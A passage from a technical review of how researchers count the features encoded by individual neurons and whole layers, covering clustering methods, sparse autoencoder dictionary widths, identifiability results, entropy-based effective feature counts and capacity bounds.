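Dividing a neuron into more pieces might raise these scores by itself, so they also split each neuron's weights into random groups. This gave a coherence of 36 and a correlation of 0.13, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the clusters. But this doesn't show that the number of clusters is right. When they replaced HDBSCAN with k-means and gave every neuron eight subunits, coherence fell to 53, but the correlation rose slightly to 0.36. If HDBSCAN's number of clusters for each neuron matched its number of concepts, both measures should have been higher with HDBSCAN.

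### NeuronScope clusters explanations

NeuronScope clusters sentences about a neuron rather than the inputs that activate it, and it doesn't use contributions. Liu and colleagues give GPT-4o the neuron's top-activating texts and ask what they have in common. A second step splits the answers into single conditions, such as "activates when phrases like 'Calculate' appear". Another model turns each condition into a vector, and HDBSCAN groups the vectors, with a minimum cluster size of two. The method gave averages of between about 2 and 5.5 concepts per neuron in three language models.

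One example shows how far the resulting concepts can be from what the neuron responds to. For neuron 8893 in Llama's fifth layer, GPT-4o wrote three explanations, which the second step split into 16 conditions. These became six concepts. Two concern comments in code, one faulty code, and another incomplete code. Someone else might reasonably count those four as two. The first explanation was about words for calculation, but none of the six concepts covers them.

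The validation in *NeuronScope* tests the wording of the concepts but not their number. A simulator uses a description to predict the neuron's activation on new text, and GPT-4o rewrites the description up to five times to improve the prediction. In Llama, this raised the average correlation between predicted and true activations from 0.33–0.46 to 0.39–0.52, depending on the layer. The rewriting can't change the number of concepts, because the clusters are already fixed when it starts. The averages also come from an unusual sample, the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer.

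### How the settings determine the count

DUNE shows most clearly how much the settings matter, because it reports results for several. The table shows the average number of clusters per neuron and the minimum share of the collected activations needed to form a cluster.

| Model and layer | Activations collected | Minimum cluster size | Smallest share | Clusters per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
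| DINOv2-B, layer 12 | 60,000 | 1,000 | 1.7% | 3.96 |
| DINOv2-B, layer 12 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 0.25% | 8 |
| DINOv2-B, layer 12 | 400,000 | 750 | 0.19% | 11.41 |
| Gemma 3 270M, layer 13 | 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% | 26.56 |
| Gemma 3 270M, layer 16 | 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% | 25.66 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, layer 21 | 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% | 28.13 |

The first three rows describe the same neurons in the same network, yet the count nearly triples across them. Collecting more activations brings in weaker ones, which may have other causes, and lets rarer concepts reach the minimum cluster size.

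Bağcı and colleagues chose the approximate averages in the last three rows. To compare DUNE with sparse autoencoders, they first fixed the size of the autoencoder's dictionary and then adjusted DUNE's settings until it produced about as many subunits. The target was 8 per neuron in most of the vision experiments and 25 in the language ones, so the averages are not evidence that neurons in language models encode three times as many concepts as neurons in vision models.

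Comparing neurons under the same settings is more informative. With 60,000 activations, DUNE split 673 of the 768 neurons in DINOv2's last layer and did not split the rest. With 400,000, the published examples range from one subunit to eight. A neuron with eight clusters probably responds to a wider variety of inputs than a neuron with one, even though neither number is a reliable count of concepts.

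Validation scores don't determine which settings are best, because the same change can worsen one score and improve another. In a separate comparison on DINOv2, reducing the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 100 lowered the coherence score from 63 to 58 but raised the correlation with a single concept from 0.29 to 0.36. Three runs on the same data produced subunits that were 92 percent similar on average, which shows that the procedure is repeatable with fixed settings but not which settings are best.

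The activation cut-off affects the count even in the simplest case. On neuron 1 of the pentagon, lowering Foote's cut-off from 75 percent to 20 percent would raise the count from one to three by adding B and E. No cut-off on high activations would include C and D, because they make the neuron's value negative. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* samples texts from a series of high percentiles instead of only the very top, which gives weaker features a better chance of appearing, but it then applies k-means with a number of clusters fixed in advance.

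### When one concept arrives by two routes

Clustering contributions assumes that each concept reaches the neuron through its own set of upstream neurons. Suppose instead that one upstream neuron detects dogs in photographs and another detects dogs in drawings, and both feed a neuron that responds to dogs in general. The contribution vectors for photographs and drawings would be perpendicular, and any of these methods would report two concepts. Whether that count is wrong depends on the definition of a feature, because the previous layer distinguishes photographed dogs from drawn ones but the neuron's own value does not.

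CLIP can also separate images that seem to activate a neuron for the same reason. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dogs' ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills because they are different objects, but PURE's contributions are similar for both. The network apparently treats them as one concept, although a person looking at the pictures would probably count two. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to separate what looks different or what the model treats as different.

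This matters for any method that clusters representations from a second model, as PRISM does with sentences and NeuronScope does with explanations, because it counts the distinctions that the second model makes. Contribution vectors avoid that problem but have their own bias. For some neurons, pictures from a single ImageNet class, such as lacewings, produced such similar contributions that PURE put them in one cluster and all the other pictures in the other.

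Deciding how finely to divide a concept also takes judgment. DUNE split neuron 139 in Gemma's layer 16 into 24 subunits. Among the eight with published descriptions, one responds to HTML tags and CSS classes in web pages, and another to font styles and sizes in web design. A coarser clustering might have combined these two.

### Random directions show patterns too

All these methods start from the observation that a neuron's top-activating inputs fall into recognisable groups. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether these groups are evidence about the neuron itself. They ran the language model BERT on about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For a given direction in the model's final layer, they took the ten sentences with the highest values and asked annotators whether they had something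 in common. The annotators didn't know whether a set came from a neuron, from a random direction or from a random draw of sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns are real, since random sentences rarely show them, but random directions show them as often as neurons do. The samples are small, so the true rates could differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. Even so, a pattern in a neuron's top activations is weak evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent it.

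The patterns also changed with the source of the text. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from one Wikipedia set began with a date and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, and a fifth collection would probably have raised that number.

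They suggest three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the highest values along one direction come from different places in different collections. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore resemble each other. Third, people see patterns readily. The most generous of the six annotators reported almost three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

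Not every pattern was an illusion of this kind. For 1.9 percent of the combinations of neuron and word tested, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's value rose, which would almost never happen by chance. Within a single collection, the share was between 23 and 30 percent, so most of these relationships did not hold across all four.

The "neurons" in this experiment were coordinates of BERT's final layer, read at a marker that stands for the whole sentence. These coordinates have no privileged basis, so it isn't surprising that they behave like random directions. The result may be weaker for neurons inside a feed-forward layer, such as those in the studies by Foote and by Liu and colleagues. It applies more directly to DUNE's experiments on language models, because the units there are outputs of a feed-forward layer after its last linear step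 and also lack a privileged basis.

A neuron's number of clusters therefore means little without a comparison to random directions. Random directions also overlap with many features, so they should produce several clusters too. If neurons and random directions in a layer both average eight clusters, the count reflects the layer and the dataset rather than the neurons. Only a difference between the two averages would show that features tend to line up with neurons. The comparison would be easy to make with contribution vectors, because a random direction has a weight for every upstream neuron, just as a neuron does. No such comparison has been published for any of the four methods.

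### How newer methods respond

Some newer methods address parts of the problem. Foote argues that clustering makes it practical to examine more examples from further down the activation range, where a simple first interpretation of the neuron often fails. *NeuronScope* combines chat transcripts with web text, which reduces dependence on one source, and tests descriptions on held-out examples instead of relying on annotators. The random splits in *DUNE* show that contributions contain useful structure, but they don't answer the objection from BERT because they randomly divide a real neuron instead of using random directions. Similar sentences also tend to activate similar upstream neurons, so contribution vectors could form clusters for the same reason that BERT's top sentences did.

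*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* clusters the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, using their CLIP representations. It scores how well separated the clusters are, how well they match the images' class labels, and how clearly each one matches a description in words. It then compares each score with a generated distribution of the scores expected by chance, without meaningful structure.

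The test for cluster separation rotates all 50 vectors together at random. This leaves every distance between them unchanged, so the rotated data have the same clusters as the original, and comparing the two can't show whether those clusters are real. The test for class labels is sounder, because it shuffles the cluster assignments and checks whether the real ones match the labels better than the shuffled ones do. But a random direction could also pass this test, since its top patches may come from a few distinct classes too.

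The same paper also tested the clusters by intervention. It replaced the part of an image that most activated a neuron with a patch matching one of the neuron's clusters, and the neuron's value rose more than it did with unrelated or misplaced patches. This confirms that the patches themselves activate the neuron, rather than something else in their original images. But the method selected the patches for their high activations, so a random direction would probably give a similar result.

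Bağcı and colleagues tested whether subunits have separate effects on a model's output. They asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, whether a picture contained a certain object, identified the subunits that most supported a "yes", and set them to zero. In one setting, this removed the object from 54 percent of the model's descriptions while preserving 67 percent of mentions of other objects. When they instead suppressed whole neurons strongly enough to remove the object from 55 percent of descriptions, only 41 percent of the other mentions remained. The subunits therefore divide a neuron's effects in a way that matters for the model's output. However, the comparison didn't include random splits, so some of the advantage may come from having more and smaller units to choose from.

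## Counting the features of a whole layer

Features that share a cluster on one neuron usually have different weights on other neurons. In the pentagon, for example, neuron 2 separates B and E, which share a cluster on neuron 1.

Recording a whole layer also makes graded features easier to handle. When a graded feature is active alone, its activation vectors all lie on one ray from the origin, like the contribution vectors in the previous section. One neuron has only two such rays, its positive and negative values, so all the features that reach it overlap. A plane has room for any number of rays. If the pentagon's features were graded and only one were active at a time, the activation vectors would form five easily counted rays. When two features are active, the vectors fill the wedge between their rays. These wedges overlap in a plane but rarely do in a wide layer.

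The task is then to find a dictionary, which is a set of directions whose sparse combinations reproduce the recorded activation vectors.

### Reading a neuron's count from a dictionary

A dictionary that matched the network's features would also give a count for each neuron. Each direction in the dictionary has d coordinates, one per neuron. A researcher would take the neuron's coordinate from every direction, multiply it by that feature's typical value when active, and count the products whose absolute value exceeds a tolerance. In the pentagon, with feature values of 1 and a tolerance of 0.5, neuron 1 has three features and neuron 2 has four.

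In a realistic layer, the count depends heavily on the tolerance. If 10,000 features with values of 1 have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a typical weight is about 0.03. On any one neuron, about 1,140 weights exceed 0.05 in absolute value, but only about 16 exceed 0.1. Doubling the tolerance cuts the count by a factor of about 70, even for someone who knows every direction exactly.

### Why a sparse autoencoder doesn't choose its own width

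Nobody knows the directions exactly in a trained network, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. In the standard version, each latent takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation vector h, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The result is the latent's activation cᵢ. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the direction of latent i. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise the average of

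‖h − (c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …)‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the latent activations, and it keeps most latents at zero on any one input. The directions are held to length 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

The researcher sets the number of latents before training. The objective does not penalise adding latents, whereas BIC penalises every extra component. Some autoencoders replace the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latent activations, so the researcher also chooses how many latents are active at once.

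The reconstruction error doesn't reveal the right width either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 small, each with twice as many latents as the one before. The table shows five of them.

| Latents | Average number active per input | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
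| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Across all eight, each doubling lowered the error by 6 to 18 percent. The improvements got smaller but didn't stop, so no width stands out as the number of features.

Another idea is to train a large dictionary and count only the latents that are ever active. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on different components of GPT-2 small. Between 20 and 90 percent of the latents were dead after training, depending on the component. But the number that stay active depends partly on the training procedure, since researchers commonly restart dead latents during training.

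### A thousand latents for two clusters

Makelov and colleagues also tested the objective on data with a known answer, drawn from two equally common normal distributions in 100 dimensions. Each distribution had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two means were 4 apart. A mixture model with the correct component shape would need only two components.

They compared two kinds of autoencoder. The first had two latents, which pointed towards the two means. For each value of λ, they searched for the bias and encoder scale that minimized its loss. The second had 1,000 latents with random directions, drawn from a scaled copy of the data distribution, and they tuned only the scale. They built these latents without training data, so more data couldn't change the comparison.

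The 1,000-latent autoencoder had the lower loss at every λ compared, up to about 7. Beyond that, the best two-latent autoencoder was active on fewer than 2 percent of inputs. Autoencoders trained with many latents on the same data also used many of their latents.

The spread within the clusters explains the result. The average squared length of a data vector is 104, and only 5 of that lies along the line through the two means. Two latents on that line therefore leave an error of at least 99, however well they identify the clusters. In the larger dictionary, a latent activates when an input's noise points far along its direction, and it then removes some of that noise from the error. The objective measures reconstruction, so it rewards describing both the noise and the clusters.

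This example has dense noise instead of sparse features, so it doesn't show that autoencoders always learn too many directions. Makelov and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small can learn too few. They studied sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, using 216 names. On one attention head, a component that moves information between words, the autoencoders often learned a separate latent for every name in the non-repeated role. For the repeated role, the autoencoders never learned latents for more than 22 names, across a wide range of dictionary sizes, penalties and training times.

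In a dictionary that the researchers built from labels, the repeated names had somewhat smaller directions. When the researchers artificially weakened the contributions of the non-repeated names, the autoencoder found more latents for the repeated ones. Strong features can therefore prevent an autoencoder from finding weaker ones, even when its dictionary has plenty of room for both.

### Latents that are made of other latents

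The penalty can also lead an autoencoder to combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary with nine can have one latent for each combination. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and each has the value 1, the penalty for the blue square is 2λ with six latents. With nine, it is about 1.41λ, because a single latent with activation √2 is enough. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation vector equally well, so an autoencoder with enough latents would learn the nine combinations, which have the lower penalty, instead of the six features.

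To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes. If a latent from the larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstruction, it contained new information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already covered much the same information. The similarity between latent directions predicted which would happen. When they doubled the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 resembled latents in the smaller dictionary. Some resembled several at once, as a "blue square" latent would.

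They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of one of the large dictionaries, to see whether those directions were sparse combinations of something simpler. This autoencoder had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five in 73 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent by chance.

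The meta-latents explained 55 percent of the variance in the latent directions. That is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent of a random direction in 768 dimensions. The other 45 percent is unexplained, and the network may well have something specific to Einstein that the parts don't cover. The experiment shows that many latents are partly composed of others, but not which level of description the network uses. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, though they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

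### When activations determine the dictionary

An autoencoder could count features if exactly one dictionary were compatible with the activations. But even the correct dictionary may allow more than one explanation of an activation vector. In the pentagon, B and E, each with a value of 1, add up to (0.62, 0), which A alone produces with a value of 0.62. An autoencoder with the correct five directions would have a lower penalty if it reported only A.

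*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2s, no vector has two different explanations that each use at most s features, because subtracting one from the other would give a dependence among at most 2s directions, fewer than the spark. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the pentagon has a spark of 3, and explanations are unique only if at most one feature is active.

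With noise, the directions also need to be well separated. One sufficient condition is low coherence, which means that even the largest overlap between any two directions is small. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers don't yet understand whether autoencoders learn dictionaries with such properties. Even for a known dictionary, the usual encoder, a single linear step with a ReLU, may be too simple to find the right combination of directions. Barez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the language model around a fixed autoencoder with low coherence. This makes the explanations unique, but the resulting count would describe the modified network.

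According to the classical results summarised by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, the activations alone determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions, if the features are exactly sparse and occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The varied combinations make it possible to separate the features. If "dog" occurs with "grass" on some inputs and with "sofa" on others, its direction is what the activations on those inputs have in common.

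Features that occur together break this condition. If two features always occur together, with values in a fixed ratio, the activations contain only one combined direction for the pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can then reliably separate them.

A one-way dependence between features is enough to make the counts for individual neurons wrong. Suppose "terrier" never occurs without "dog", and the two features have perpendicular directions and values of 1. With the correct dictionary, a picture of a terrier has a penalty of 2λ. An alternative dictionary has one latent for "dog" and another for the combined direction, which lowers the penalty for terriers to 1.41λ and leaves it unchanged for other dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. The alternative dictionary has the right number of latents, but it gives the wrong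 counts for individual neurons. A neuron with weight 1 for "dog" and 0 for "terrier" encodes one feature, yet its weights in the alternative dictionary are 1 and 0.71, which would normally count as two.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tests a sparse autoencoder on such nested features, using a synthetic dictionary with known directions. In 200 fits, the autoencoder never recovered the full dictionary and matched only a small proportion of the features, despite near-perfect reconstruction. It also never merged features in the expected way. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is correct.

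Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, prove that an autoencoder can recover the true features under three conditions: the features are so sparse that almost no input has more than one, the autoencoder uses a sparse activation function such as the ReLU, and it has at least as many latents as features. This result can't be used to count a layer's features, because the uniqueness proof assumes exactly as many latents as features. If there were more latents than features, two latents could share one feature's direction and split its activation without changing the reconstruction.

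With a ReLU, the recovery result also requires that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes this restriction as well. At most 2d such directions fit in d dimensions. The pentagon has five directions in two dimensions, which exceeds the limit of four.

Cui and colleagues argue that extreme sparsity is also necessary. Their counterexample has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The published calculation assumes the first two features are active and contains an error, because the autoencoder recovers both. The example works if the last two are active instead, since they cancel and leave nothing to recover. This corrected example shows that recovery can fail when features occur together, but not that it always does. According to Levine, it is an open problem exactly when correlated features lead an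 autoencoder to merge directions.

Good scores on other tests are not conclusive either. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which some autoencoders' directions had barely moved from their random starting values, yet these autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Effective features from entropy

Instead of counting latents, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* measures how evenly the activity is spread over them. The calculation has three steps:

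1. Add up each latent's activation over all inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i's share, pᵢ.
2. Calculate the number of effective features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The expression in the brackets is the entropy of the shares.
3. Divide by the layer's width to get ψ = F/d. A value above 1 is meant to indicate superposition.

For example, if three latents have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04 and F is about 2.83. With three equal shares, F would be exactly 3. If the pentagon's five features were equally active and the autoencoder had one latent for each, F would be 5 and ψ would be 2.5.

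The main validation used 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost total. The values of ψ calculated from autoencoder activations had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. This shows that the autoencoder preserves the ordering of the networks well. It is weaker evidence that the values of ψ are accurate feature counts, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged, and because the reference values also measure superposition rather than counting features directly.

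A test on small networks with compiled programs provides more evidence about absolute values. For a program that reverses a sequence, the compiled network had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. Compressing it towards 12 dimensions did little harm, but compressing it further damaged its performance. For a sorting program, the limit was about 10 dimensions. For both programs, F was close to the number of dimensions the network needed. However, neither network showed superposition, so the test doesn't establish that F is accurate when ψ is well above 1.

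The effect of dictionary size on F depends on the penalty λ. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three simple logical tasks, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if λ was at least 0.1. With λ at 0.01, F kept growing across all the sizes tested, up to 16 times the number of neurons. With λ at 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* therefore recommends comparing networks under the same settings instead of relying on absolute values of F.

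F can level off at the wrong value. Suppose the network with three colours and three shapes has six neurons and six perpendicular features, and all nine combinations are equally common. The six-latent dictionary gives F = 6 and ψ = 1, which is correct because there is no superposition. The nine-latent dictionary gives F = 9 and ψ = 1.5 for the same activations. A stronger penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary more, so the penalty that stops F from growing can also make it wrong.

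F is also much less sensitive to rare concepts than a count should be. Suppose ten latents each have 9 percent of the activity and 1,000 others share the remaining 10 percent equally. All 1,010 latents are in use, but F is only about 22. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active, but F was 5,600. This difference is intentional, because F estimates how many channels the layer would need to transmit its typical activity without interference. As with the effective number from kurtosis, a few strong features can dominate the result. The shares also depend on the inputs, so giving the same network more computer code and less fiction would change F without changing what the network can represent.

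### How many features a layer could hold

Another approach is to ask how many features would fit in a layer of a given width. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, answer this for the additive model without noise. They require every feature to have a fixed linear readout that gives its value, which lies between −1 and 1, to within an error ε whenever at most s features are active.

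They prove that a width of order s² log M is enough for M features. The proof uses random directions, in which each coordinate is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. If every overlap between two directions is below ε/s, then s active features can disturb a reading by less than ε in total. Suitable directions exist whenever

M < exp(dε² / 4s²)

The table shows this formula's results for a layer with 4,096 neurons and an error of 0.5, which is just small enough to tell an on feature from an off one.

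| Features active at once, s | Number of features guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 28,000 |
| 10 | 13 |

The guaranteed number of features falls very quickly as s rises. At s = 10 the formula guarantees only 13, which is useless because 4,096 perpendicular directions would hold 4,096. Other arrangements could do better than the formula, but they would not need much less width. Garg and colleagues prove that any arrangement needs a width of at least order (s²/log s) log(M/s), which grows almost as fast as s².

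The proof uses the table of every readout's response to every feature. The table's rank can't exceed d, but a table in which each readout responds almost only to its own feature has a high rank. So if d is too small, some readout must respond noticeably to at least 2s other features. At least s of these responses have the same sign, and when those s features are active together, their interference exceeds ε.

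A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width of only order s log(M/s), so doubling s roughly doubles the required width instead of quadrupling it. Adding only a bias and an activation function to each linear readout doesn't achieve this if the readout has to work for every combination of s features. The ReLU decoder studied by Ivanitskiy and colleagues can work with less width because it only has to succeed with high probability on random inputs.

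These results describe what a well-designed layer could store, and a trained layer may store far less. A layer with random weights has the same capacity as a trained layer of the same width, but it has learned nothing. In the toy experiments with five features and two neurons, the trained model represented only two of the features when all five were always active. Estimating M from the formula would also require values for s and ε, and small errors in either would change the estimate enormously. For example, going from four active features to five in the table reduces the guarantee by a factor of more than 300.

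The word "capacity" also has several meanings. Shi and colleagues list seven, including one that assigns each feature a fraction of a dimension according to how much its direction overlaps with the others. Each of the five features in the pentagon gets 0.4, and these add up to two, the number of dimensions. Another meaning is the number of new features that a layer can compute from existing ones. This number is limited to order d²/log d for networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise combinations, such as "A and B", even though a layer can store exponentially many features.

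### Counting what a decoder can recover

Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree, a count based on recovery. It requires a list of candidate features, a class of allowed decoders and a tolerance. A feature counts as recovered if a decoder from the class explains all but the tolerated share of its variance. The packing degree is the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder can recover, divided by d.

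The packing degree of the neuron z = f₁ − f₂ depends strongly on the decoder and the tolerance. When each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, a ReLU decoder leaves about 1 percent of each feature's variance unexplained, so the packing degree is 2 at a tolerance of 2 percent and 0 at a tolerance of 0.5 percent. With linear decoders, it is 0 at either tolerance. When the firing rate rises to p = 0.1, the ReLU decoder leaves 11 percent of the variance unexplained, and the packing degree is 0 at both tolerances.

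The packing degree measures superposition, so it leaves out features that don't overlap with any others. A layer with d perpendicular features would have a packing degree of 0, although all d features are recoverable. Dropping the overlap requirement and keeping the other conditions gives a count of all the features.

For a trained network, the list of candidate features is the hardest part to supply. A researcher could label inputs for 500 properties and find that linear decoders recover 430 of them to within 10 percent. This would show that the layer contains information about those 430, but it wouldn't rule out thousands of unlabelled others. The list could also be too long, because sums such as "cat plus car" are recoverable whenever their parts are. Taking the list from a sparse autoencoder avoids the labelling, but the number of candidates then depends on the researcher's choice of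 dictionary width.

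## What a feature count can support in interpretability research

Researchers usually want a feature count for another purpose, such as calling a neuron monosemantic (responsive to only one thing), choosing the width of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, predicting what else will change when they edit a neuron, or building a layer wide enough to avoid superposition. Each purpose requires different information, and few require an exact M.

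### Calling a neuron monosemantic

Calling a neuron monosemantic means that M = 1, or that only one feature has a weight above some tolerance. Both definitions put an upper limit on the number of features, but activation data can generally establish only a lower limit. Researchers can therefore refute the label by finding a second feature, but can't prove it by failing to find one.

Recent studies support a weaker claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that runs only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts, on each word. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which upstream neurons drove them and how they affected downstream neurons. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed that of the others. Most of a neuron's influence came from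 the top and bottom 3 percent of its activations. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Because that figure is an average, a weak feature could still matter a great deal on one input in 10,000.

Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in Qwen3-32B have one main meaning, and another 7 percent have two related ones. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one meaning. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

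Results from one model may not carry over to another. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each word to limit the rise in error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold.

A neuron can also have several meanings on the input side but only one on the output side. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. A claim that a neuron is monosemantic therefore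 needs to specify the input or output side, the set of inputs and the cutoff. Researchers can test a claim such as "One mode accounts for 95 percent of this neuron's effect on this text."

### Choosing a dictionary's width

A dictionary covers a whole layer, and the counts for individual neurons don't add up to the layer's count because many neurons can encode the same feature. In the pentagon, the two neurons encode five and four features, but the layer has only five features, not nine. The layer must have at least as many features as any one of its neurons, but this lower bound is usually far too small to set the dictionary's width.

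The researcher has to choose the dictionary's width anyway, so performance on a task is a more practical guide than M. Someone who wants to detect harmful text can compare dictionaries on held-out labelled examples and also check whether a dictionary is necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons as detectors without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

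### Predicting the side effects of an edit

If a neuron encodes several features, setting it to zero to remove one of them also affects the others. The size of the side effect depends much more on the features' weights and firing rates, and on how later layers use the neuron, than on the number of features.

For example, suppose the target feature has weight 1, and every feature fires independently on 1 percent of inputs. If the neuron has one other feature, also with weight 1, setting the neuron to zero removes an average squared contribution of 0.01 from that feature. If it instead has 99 other features, each with weight 0.1, their average squared contributions add up to 0.0099. The total disturbance is almost the same with M = 2 as with M = 100, but in the second case it consists of many small errors, which later layers may or may not tolerate.

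A researcher can measure side effects directly by making the edit and testing the model on other tasks, as Haider and colleagues did with activation ranges. A good description of the neuron can also help. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to simulate strong activations word by word, and the simulated values undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. They also examined models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the removal methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, so a feature that no longer fires on test questions could still be present.

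### Building a layer wide enough to avoid superposition

This use does need M, or at least an upper limit on it, for the whole layer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task in which M is known. Each input contains several numbers between 0 and 1 for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input into d numbers, then calculates a score for each class.

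They attacked the network with small changes to the input. An attack succeeded if it changed the network's answer but not the correct class, which they recalculated from the altered input. When the number of dimensions, d, equalled the number of classes, the class directions were perpendicular to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any attack strength tested. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded by exploiting interference. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the attacks' changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the best changes predicted from the feature directions.

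This control works because the designers chose the features. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues knew the number of classes but not the number of other features. They compared each attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from overlaps between class directions. For ten classes, the correlation between the two was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. For 100 classes, it was still 0.34 with 100 dimensions. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, can have overlapping directions even when there are enough dimensions to separate them.

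Extra neurons don't help if training leaves them unused. Stevinson and colleagues also trained a classifier with 384 dimensions for ten classes and varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As they increased the penalty, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Resistance to attacks also cannot replace a feature count. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability in their toy networks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a sharp dip in vulnerability when features form opposite pairs, so vulnerability also depends on how features are arranged. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that training against attacks can increase the number of effective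 features when the task is simple relative to the network's capacity, and reduces it when the task is complex. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

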